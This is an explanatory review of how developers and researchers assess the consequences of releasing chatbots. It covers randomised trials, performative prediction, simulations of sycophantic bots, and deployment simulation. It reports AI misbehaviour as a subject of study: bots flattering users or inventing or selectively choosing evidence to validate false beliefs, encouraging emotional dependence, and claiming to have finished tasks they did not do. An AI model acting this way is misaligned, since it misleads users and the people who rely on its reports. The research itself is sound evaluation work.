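# Assessing the consequences of releasing interactive AI models whose behaviour depends on their users

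## What makes an interactive model hard to assess before release

An interactive model is an AI that answers open-ended messages over many turns, so its behaviour depends on what users say to it. ChatGPT and other general chatbots run on such models. Before releasing one, a developer has to judge whether the good it will do outweighs the harm, without knowing what people will ask, how the answers will change them, or what effects will appear months later. Researchers study this with mathematical models, replayed conversations, experiments on volunteers, limited releases and records of real use.

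The consequences of releasing some other kinds of AI are much easier to assess. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading a breast X-ray. In the control group, two radiologists read each image, as is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each image, and helped them spot cancers. Screening with the AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed later, usually before the next round. This rate was 1.55 per thousand women with the AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to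 chance, but the result was enough to show that the new method was not worse by more than the 20% margin in the protocol. The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

The mammography system is a static model, meaning that people use it for a fixed task with a fixed kind of input and do not steer it. Every input is a breast X-ray. Every case has a right answer, which usually becomes known later, and the software's analysis does not change the tumour itself.

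### The trial that nobody has run

A randomised trial of a general chatbot would assign people by chance to have it or go without, then compare results after a few years. Choosing what to measure would be hard, because no single outcome covers uses as different as writing a cover letter, asking about a rash and seeking support during a divorce. The control group would also be a problem, since people who go without one chatbot can use another, and they live and work among people who use chatbots.

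Chatbots also change so quickly that by the end of a long trial, nobody would still be using the model it tested. Gommers and colleagues began enrolling women in their mammography trial in April 2021 and published the main result in January 2026. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested 26 models from six companies for violations such as encouraging emotional attachment, and found that the Grok family went from the highest rate of violations to the lowest in 19 months.

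The closest experiment so far tested the effect of taking AI assistants away rather than introducing them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day. Loneliness fell slightly further in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and its members met more people in person. Some said they asked friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, broader well-being or time spent working. The study is good evidence about what happens when regular users stop using AI assistants. It can't isolate the effect of one model, because the block covered them all, and it doesn't show what happened when these people first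 started using chatbots. Hours worked are also a weak measure of benefit, since someone can work the same hours and get less done.

In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used three waves of a survey of US adults to imitate a randomised trial. They reasoned that nobody had examined whether AI use causes mental health problems. This method depends on the survey having recorded the other ways heavy users differ from everyone else.

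### Release, behaviour and consequence

A model, in the narrow sense, is a trained network together with its weights, the numbers set during training. Release means making it available outside its developer. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) discusses publishing the weights, supplying them only on request, and opening a small demonstration behind a password. It also covers staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. The form of release matters for assessment because a developer can close a demonstration when something goes wrong, but can't recall copies of openly published weights.

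Behaviour is what the model outputs, and a consequence is what changes in people or in society because of it. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to consequences, because a user may laugh off a dreadful reply and a polite one may have large effects. A release decision requires an estimate of the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the model and what would have happened without it. If someone gets sound advice about a rash from a chatbot but would have found the same advice with a search engine, the benefit of the chatbot is close to zero, however good the reply was. Harms that would have occurred without the model should be discounted in the same way.

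Sycophancy, which comes up constantly in this field, is a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user regardless of what is true or good for them. It is hard to measure because agreement is not in itself a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model validates a claim or self-assessment that it should have corrected or resisted.

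### The same weights can behave differently

A model's behaviour can vary after release even if the developer never changes its weights. Each reply depends on the weights and on at least four other things: the user's message, the conversation so far, any stored memory about the user, and the instructions of the operator (the company that runs the service). Replies also vary because a model usually picks its words with some randomness.

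Whether a reply is harmful can depend on the earlier conversation. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "I agree with you!", which is fine on its own but offensive after a hateful remark. The conversation can also affect how well a model performs a task. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 15 leading models on six kinds of task, in which performance fell by about 39% on average when testers spread the same instructions over several turns.

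A chatbot's memory of a user can make it more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without each student's history. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what the chatbot had learned about the student, raised overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly, so length alone does not seem to be the cause.

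The operator's instructions can also change how a model behaves. In a pilot for *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot that gave relationship advice sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. The team rewrote the instructions, ran further pilots, and judged the problem solved without retraining the model.

It follows that a model has no single rate of misbehaviour. The rate after release is a sum over situations:

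R = Σ f(c) × q(c)

Here f(c) is the share of conversations in which situation c arises, and q(c) is the probability that the model shows the behaviour in that situation. A developer can estimate q(c) for any situation it thinks to try. The shares f(c) depend on the users, and before release the developer can at best infer them from how people used earlier models. Suppose a model flatters users in 1% of conversations with a memory profile and 0.1% of those without. If 10% of conversations have a profile, the overall rate is 0.19%. If the operator switches memory on for most people and the share rises to 80%, the same model with the same weights has an overall rate of 0.82%, more than four times as high.

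### Four differences

| | Mammography AI | General chatbot | Difficulty for assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Breast X-rays | Anything a user can write | Testers can try only a sliver of what will come |
| Use | One task per screening examination | Many conversations over months | Small effects can add up unseen |
| Response of the person | The tumour does not react to the reading | Users' habits, beliefs and goals shift | The thing under measurement moves |
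| People outside the exchange | Little affected | Friends, colleagues, doctors, other patients | Harms and benefits also fall on people who never used the model |

The contrast is partly one of degree. All four differences apply at once to a chatbot, but some could also apply to radiology software. For example, radiologists might come to rely on it, and a hospital might reorganise its staff around it.

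The same user behaviour can mean different things in one conversation and over many. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, describe a user who shows signs of a mental health problem ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but over ten weekly conversations it may mean the person is in growing trouble, even though the amount of text is about the same. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for users' well-being, argues that single-session tests are good at detecting whether a reply pleases the user but poor at detecting regret, entrenched beliefs or gradual over-reliance. Such tests presumably miss slow benefits too. A pupil who improves over a term with a chatbot tutor may show nothing remarkable in the first session.

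There is some direct evidence that users change in response to a model. In their main study, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. People's sense of the AI as competent, useful and close shifted over the week, and this came more from repeated exposure than from whether the model had personal information about them. So users can change somewhat within a week even if the model keeps no memory of them. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues against audits that define harm only once, at the start, because what people count as harm may also change.

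### From one reply to the next model

A single reply can have consequences well beyond the conversation. Suppose a patient with back pain asks a chatbot whether she needs a scan, and the reply mentions a rare condition. She comes to believe she may have it and presses her doctor for a test. The doctor orders one, and somebody else waits longer for the machine. If enough patients do the same, the hospital buys another scanner or tightens its rules on who gets a scan. The patient also marks the reply as helpful, the developer adds her rating to its training data, and the next model is slightly more likely to mention rare conditions. Whether the reply did good or harm depends partly on what the scan finds, which nobody could have known from the reply alone.

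Evidence supports several of these links, some more strongly than others. The step from reply to belief can be indirect. Dinan and colleagues describe an exchange from an earlier safety study in which a participant told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that they were taking the opioid OxyContin and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the participant took to mean that drinking was safe until then. The study classed the potential harm of this misunderstanding as death. Checking the reply by itself would not have revealed the danger.

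*Directional AI Advice* (2026) tested the middle of the chain with an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. These patients had more diagnostic tests, and the increase was still 1.6 percentage points in the following months, though the researchers call this evidence suggestive. An initial fall in their prescriptions faded. They were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice. The researchers found no change in how the physicians treated everyone else, so the chatbot affected the care of patients who had access to it but seems not to have affected the care of others. Long chains of effects are possible, but it would be a mistake to assume that every one runs to the end.

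Training on human preferences seems to encourage flattery less than many people suppose. Developers commonly train models on people's choices between two replies, and a popular explanation of sycophancy is that people choose flattery. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters preferred the more agreeable reply in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with the rest tied. In a dataset that drew on annotators in five countries, the two figures were almost equal. The people a developer asks to compare replies therefore affect how much flattery, if any, its next model learns.

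### A problem with a history

Bergman and colleagues (2022) argue that the costs and benefits of releasing a conversational model are hard to determine because the model depends on the unknown inputs of users, who return repeatedly and steer it in unpredictable directions. The difficulty is greatest when effects appear only "after cascades of uncertain consequences at different time scales". They give the example of a companion chatbot for lonely people, which might comfort millions while making some of them less willing to put up with human company. They also propose a framework for release decisions and warn against basing those decisions on imagined harms alone.

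Developers had already seen that users can affect how an interactive model behaves. Microsoft unveiled Tay, an experimental chatbot, on a Wednesday in March 2016, and some users set out to provoke it. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that by Friday the company's head of research was apologising for the bot's offensive tweets.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues later argued more generally, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), that developers can forecast a large model's average error quite well from its size, training data and computing power. But they may not discover particular abilities until some input draws them out. The paper's example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3 that players learned to manipulate into discussing any subject.

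Testers can run a static test, in which they give a model fixed prompts and score its replies, on an interactive model as well as a static one. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that such tests dominate the field and miss behaviour that builds up over a conversation. But static tests make comparison easier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave every model the same prepared contexts and questions, so they could compare models and contexts directly, which is difficult when every conversation develops differently. The limitation is that nobody in the test reacts to the model's replies.

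ImpactBench instead puts simulated users into 48,540 six-turn conversations. The ten models tested showed the beneficial behaviour the testers were looking for in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. These figures measure only the models' behaviour. They can't measure how the conversations would change a person's life, because a language model plays the user. The Swedish researchers, who had a much simpler system to assess, tested it with working radiologists and then waited to see which women developed cancer.

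## Mathematical models of how effects build up over time

An analyst could turn the back-pain example into a calculation. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot about back pain, and 10% of the replies mention a rare condition. Of the people who get such a reply, 20% start to worry, 25% of the worried ask for a scan, and doctors agree to 40% of the requests. Multiplying the five numbers gives 2,000 scans a year. These figures are invented, but real estimates would also be uncertain, and each step in the calculation adds to the uncertainty of the result.

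If each number could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the worst case is that all five are wrong in the same direction by that much. If all five are too low, the true answer is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times the estimate, or 64,000 scans. If all five are too high, it is about 60 scans. If the errors are independent, some numbers will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error of five equally uncertain numbers is √5 times the error of one, which gives a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, and a range of roughly 420 to 9,400 scans. An analyst who takes several of the numbers from one unrepresentative survey can't count on this cancelling, and should expect the combined error to be a factor between 4.7 and 32.

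Learning one of the five numbers exactly reduces the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 4. It helps much more if that number is far more uncertain than the rest. If one number is uncertain by a factor of ten and the other four by a factor of two, the combined factor is about 15, and learning the most uncertain one exactly reduces it to 4. The alternative is to measure the end of the chain directly, as the experiment with randomly chosen patients did for diagnostic tests.

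The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If an analyst estimates that a model's benefits are three times its harms, and each side is a product of five such links, the ratio of three is uncertain by a factor of about nine. The benefits could be anywhere from about a third of the harms to about 27 times the harms.

If the last link in the chain feeds back into the first, the effect repeats. Suppose each pass produces a further effect g times as large as the one before. The total, as a multiple of the initial effect, is 1 + g + g² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below one. This multiple is 5 when g = 0.8 and 10 when g = 0.9, so a small error in estimating the strength of the feedback can double the answer. If g is one or more, the sum has no limit.

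### When release changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of loop a general mathematical form. In the paper, a prediction is "performative" if it influences what it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model that makes the smallest error on data from one fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people are living with model θ. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it brings about:

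θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

If a developer retrained a stable model on data gathered after its release, the same model would come out.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, shows how this works. A coin lands heads 70% of the time when nobody makes a forecast. Each percentage point above 50% in a forecast adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. A forecaster who has studied the coin announces 70%, and the chance becomes 74%. After retraining, the forecast is 74% and the chance 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where the forecast equals the chance of heads. However, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 83%, because an exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that makes this forecast performatively optimal. It is optimal only by the chosen measure of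 error, which does not show whether anyone is better off with a more predictable coin.

Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does under a condition with three quantities. The first, ε, is the sensitivity of the data, meaning the most that the distribution can move for a given change in the model. The second, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and so how firmly the data pin down one best model. The third, β, measures how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

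ε < γ/β

In words, people's reaction to a change in the model has to be weak compared with how strongly the data favour one best model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats the warning that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any assumption fails. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of failure, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also points out that a stable point may not exist in such cases.

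Applying the theorem directly to a chatbot is hard to justify. The theorem assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, which is not true of a large neural network. It also assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data both times, but the five-day relationship study found that people's view of a chatbot changes with exposure alone.

The definitions are still useful because they show what is wrong with a test set gathered before release. Such a set comes from D(θ_old), which reflects how people behave with the previous model or with none, so a score on it estimates how well the new model does in the old model's world. The release decision depends on how well the new model does in the world after its own release, and a bigger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In the coin example, the 70% forecast has an average squared error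 of 0.21 on old data and 0.194 once released, so the old test overstates its error. If the coin instead moved away from forecasts by the same amount, the error after release would be 0.226, and the old test would understate it. In the formula for a model's overall rate of misbehaviour, the shares f(c) depend on which model the developer releases.

The gap between the two scores is small if the new model is close to the old one or if people hardly react to the difference. Developers rarely know how strongly people will react. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, simulated loan applicants using starting data from a real credit dataset, but had to assume how the applicants would respond.

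*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a newer, more optimistic result for cases where people react strongly to a model. It lists chatbots and AI assistants among the systems that people react to. Hardt assumes that the outcome has two parts, one that the model influences and a "stable signal" that it doesn't. For a video site, the stable signal might be the quality of a video, while the site's own ranking also affects how long people watch. Hardt proved that retraining settles even if the model's influence is much larger than the signal, provided the developer adds a strong enough penalty on large predictions. If clicks depend 90% on ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining still ends up ordering the videos by quality. Only the order is reliable, since the feedback still distorts the absolute numbers.

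Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If each round trains on 10% fresh human text and 90% output of the last model, the model's distance from the human distribution shrinks by a tenth each round and falls to a tenth of its starting value after 22 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old data and adds to it in the same proportions, the distance shrinks much more slowly, and a tenfold reduction takes about ten billion times as many rounds. Both results assume that the fresh text is independent of the model. That is doubtful for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because people who have talked to it for months may write and think differently.

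### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Performative prediction treats users as a distribution. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model of a conversation to study how a single person's beliefs might change. The work responds to reports of users who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long chatbot conversations. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule without error. She wants to know whether a statement, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In the model it is true, and she initially gives it a probability of 50%. Each round then goes as follows.

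1. The user states a view. She picks it at random according to her current belief, so at 70% confidence that vaccines are dangerous she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot draws two pieces of evidence. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot chooses what to report. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the view she just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random.
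4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot picked its evidence impartially.

Evidence that vaccines are dangerous has probability 3/5 if they are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so each reply presenting such evidence multiplies the user's odds of "dangerous" by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. Evidence the other way divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, one reply for "dangerous" raises her confidence in it to 60%, and two raise it to 69%. She first passes 99% when replies for the false view outnumber those against it by twelve, which puts the odds at 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds.

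The simulations covered 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from π = 0 to π = 1. With an impartial bot, hardly any users spiral, because each step is towards the truth 60% of the time and the chance of ever falling twelve steps behind is (2/3)^12, or less than 0.8%. The rate of false certainty is significantly higher even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic, and it keeps rising with π. When every reply is sycophantic, half of users become certain of something false and the other half become equally certain of the truth. Neither group has learned anything, because the bot only repeated their own guesses back to them.

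To separate the effects of flattery from those of falsehood, the team also simulated a bot that invents evidence at random, regardless of what the user thinks. This bot misled some users, but at every level it did so less often than the sycophantic bot. Random errors tend to cancel out over many rounds, while errors that follow the user's opinion reinforce it.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was a truthful bot that may choose which evidence to mention but can't make any up. The other was a forewarned user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and tries to work out from its replies how often it is.

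| | User who trusts the bot | Forewarned user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot can invent evidence | False certainty rises with sycophancy and reaches 50% | Much lower; above the impartial baseline when 10–50% of replies are sycophantic, and declining from 60% |
| Bot selects among true facts | Lower, but above the baseline from 10% | Lower than for a trusting user, but above the baseline from 20% |

True facts can mislead even a perfect reasoner because the bot chooses which of two pieces of evidence to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic bot can support her unless both pieces point the other way, which happens 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). So she hears support for the false view 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial bot. Once she is more than about 71% confident in the falsehood, true facts make her more confident in it on average. These probabilities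 imply that roughly 15% of trusting users become certain of the falsehood when every reply is selective, compared with 50% when the bot can invent evidence.

Forewarned users do best against an extreme flatterer, because it is easy to detect. A bot that flatters half the time is harder to detect, and it is still informative enough for users to have reason to listen. A bot that flatters by choosing which true facts to present is even harder to detect, and it caused more false certainty among forewarned users than a bot that made facts up. The effects of warning users and restricting the bot to true statements therefore don't simply add up, and a developer who tested each remedy separately could misjudge the effect of using both.

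### Which assumptions do the work

Chandra and colleagues go too far when they describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. The trusting user is ideal only in how she calculates. For 100 rounds, she treats every reply as a fair sample of the evidence, even though the chatbot keeps agreeing with her. A real person who paid less attention, or who thought chatbots were unreliable, would reason less well but come to less harm. The forewarned user answers part of this objection, but she too has no other source of information.

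The strength of the evidence matters a great deal. If each reply multiplied the odds by 1.1 instead of 1.5, she would need 49 net validating replies to pass 99%, and few conversations stay on one question for that long. Her starting belief matters less. If she began 90% sure of the truth, she would need 17 net replies instead of 12. Chandra and colleagues report that changing the starting belief or the threshold alters the overall rates but not the pattern between conditions. This is reassuring about the mechanism, but estimating how often the effect occurs requires the rates.

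The level of sycophancy is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues give a rough estimate of 50–70% for leading models, based on a test of medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, report that models in this test behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The second figure seems closer to the rate of behaviour that would mislead someone. The mathematical model gives very different results at π = 0.6 and π = 0.15, which are close to these two figures.

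Real users also leave. If a user has a 5% chance of ending the conversation for good after each reply, only 54% are still there after twelve replies and 13% after forty. Users can also check their belief against an independent source. A source no more informative than one of the bot's facts would help little, because on average it moves the user only a fifth of a step towards the truth, while each reply from a bot that always validates moves her a whole step the other way. A decisive check helps much more. A result that is a hundred times more likely if the belief is false, such as a mathematician finding the error in a supposed proof, cancels eleven validating replies. The simulation can't show how often people make such checks or whether they accept the answer.

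Some evidence supports the assumption that people take selected examples at face value. Batista and Griffiths start from a similar model, in which the chatbot draws its examples from the user's own hypothesis instead of from the world. They prove that, on average, the user's belief doesn't change. With the likelihoods of 3/5 and 2/5 used above, someone who is 60% confident in a hypothesis goes up to 69% with probability 52% and down to 50% with probability 48%, which averages 60%. But a person who keeps stating the same hypothesis keeps receiving examples that fit it, and grows more certain.

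They tested this on 557 people, who had three rounds with a chatbot to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Of the people who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on how to choose examples. Confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale with random sequences and rose by 5.4 points with the uninstructed chatbot. The confirming version was meant to give only examples that fit the true rule, so it resembles the truthful but selective bot.

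The results for confidence support the model better than those for discovery. Of the people who received deliberately confirming examples, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those who received disconfirming ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Among people whose chatbot was told to praise them warmly, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests that the choice of examples hinders discovery more than compliments do. More people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating in the random condition than in any other. The experiment also used only three rounds of a number puzzle with nothing at stake, so its results may not apply to beliefs that people have held for years.

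### Tipping points and other people

In the Bayesian model, more sycophancy means steadily more false certainty among trusting users. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, published a model in June in which the harm can instead appear suddenly. They describe belief by its log-odds, H, which is zero when the user is undecided, positive when she leans towards the delusion and negative when she leans towards reality. In the simplest case it changes over time according to

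dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans. Its strength, a, is how much the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how much she likes being flattered. The second term pulls her back towards doubt, with a strength set by r. If a is less than 2r, she drifts back to being undecided. If a is greater than 2r, the undecided state becomes unstable and she settles into one of two firm beliefs, depending on which way she leaned.

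With r = 0.5, the tipping point is at a = 1. At a = 0.9 the user ends up undecided, at a = 1.2 she settles at about 74% confidence, and at a = 2 she settles at about 90%. A developer who tested only below the threshold would see no lasting effect and might wrongly conclude that a slightly more agreeable model was also safe. Because a is the echo strength multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, the same chatbot can be harmless to one person and not to another. With an echo strength of 1.2, a user whose liking for flattery is 0.7 stays below the threshold, while a user whose liking for flattery is 1.2 is well above it. An average over users could completely hide the effect on the second user.

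The model also allows for recovery, because good outside evidence adds a steady push towards reality, and a strong enough push makes the false belief unstable. At a = 2 the push has to be about eleven times as strong as at a = 1.2, so correction gets much harder as the feedback grows. To detect a sycophantic bot, Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several separate conversations from a position of doubt, each leaning slightly in a different direction, and checking whether the evidence it gives changes with the lean. This test is easy to run and doesn't depend on the mathematical model, whose parameters a and r nobody has measured in a real person.

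In *Teacher Knows It Best*, the same three researchers (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) extended their work to simulated networks of people who each talk to a chatbot and are also pulled towards the views of those they know. Without outside help, the network stayed stuck in the false belief. When a few of the best-connected people learned the truth and passed it on, the average belief moved away from it. This is not very surprising, because the informed people in the model ignore everyone else and become more convinced at a constant rate without limit, so the others eventually have to follow. The model is more useful as a reminder that a chatbot's effect depends on who else its users talk to. The paper also describes work by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral.

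All of these models rely on assumptions about how influence works. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates influence from 390,447 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The team then fitted a statistical model in which each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, with an influence that fades over time. The statistical model fitted the data significantly better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user.

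The influence faded quickly. Half of a chatbot message's effect on the user was gone within 0.81 of the user's turns, and less than a tenth would remain after three. In the Bayesian model, by contrast, a reply counts just as much 90 rounds later. With fading this fast, even an unbroken run of delusional replies builds up to less than twice the effect of a single one. The strongest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, which the Bayesian model leaves out. If that is right, developers should test how a model answers a single worrying message and also, as Mehta and colleagues recommend, whether it can recover after a bad reply.

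There are good reasons to be cautious about these estimates. The labels describe what people wrote, and someone can stop mentioning a belief without giving it up. The participants were mostly recruited through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the data can't show how conversations go for everyone else. Better predictions of the next message don't prove influence, since something outside the conversation, such as lost sleep, could affect both sides of it.

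None of this work measures how often real users become falsely certain. Running 10,000 simulated conversations gives a precise answer for the simulated user but no information about anyone else. Chandra and colleagues quote a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people, but their model can't be used to determine whether the share is 0.1% or a thousandth of that. To find out, an analyst would need to know how many people return again and again to one doubtful belief, how often the chatbot supports it, how many of them never check, and how many would have come to believe it anyway. Those numbers form another chain, in which errors grow as they do in the first. The models do establish that a chatbot can lead a careful reasoner into confident error even if nobody intends it and the chatbot makes no false statements.

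## Forecasting misbehaviour from samples of past conversations

The easiest number in that chain to estimate before release is how often the chatbot gives a particular kind of bad reply. Developers have to estimate it from a sample of messages, because there are too many possible messages to test them all. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. That allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different messages of 20 tokens (about 15 English words). Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^60 made sense, a machine that tried a billion sensible messages a second would need more than 10^17 years to try them all. What testers learn from a sample depends on how large it is and where it comes from.

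### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose testers check n conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a sample of one million conversations contains no failures, the upper bound is three failures per million. A model that failed at that rate would fail 3,000 times in a billion conversations. It might never fail, since the rule gives only an upper bound.

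By the same arithmetic, testers need about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, where p is the fraction of conversations in which it occurs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that with 100,000 conversations, testers can expect to catch a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

The rule is optimistic in practice. It assumes that every failure in the sample is spotted, and if the checker misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that the conversations are independent, but a million conversations from 100,000 people who each ask much the same thing ten times may provide little more information than 100,000 conversations. The hardest condition to satisfy is that the sample must have the same mix of conversations as the model will have after release.

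### Replaying real conversations

Developers often test a new model on difficult prompts, many of them taken from conversations in which earlier models failed. These tests show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often such cases come up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, cautions that error rates on its difficult prompts do not represent average use. In the formula for a model's overall rate of misbehaviour, R = Σ f(c) × q(c), the tests measure q(c) for a few chosen situations but not the shares f(c).

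Deployment simulation is meant to get both from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in five steps.

1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which is called the conversation prefix, and discards the rest.
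2. **Regenerate.** The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Estimate.** A language model with fixed grading instructions counts each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the developer applies the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

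For example, one prefix might end with a user asking where to eat in Lisbon. If the new model recommends a restaurant and claims to have eaten there, the grader counts this as a claim of experience in the physical world, a category that OpenAI tracks.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harassment, encouraging emotional dependence and claiming to have finished a task without doing it. It included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and anything with a file attached. Its forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining conversations.

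The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They improved the method after release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### How good the forecasts were

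A developer may first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The team compared how well simulation and the difficult prompts predicted this for the types of forbidden content that both methods covered. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

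This is a good result, though the gap is partly due to how the team scored ties. Three of the 13 cases involved extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and simulation got all four right. When small changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

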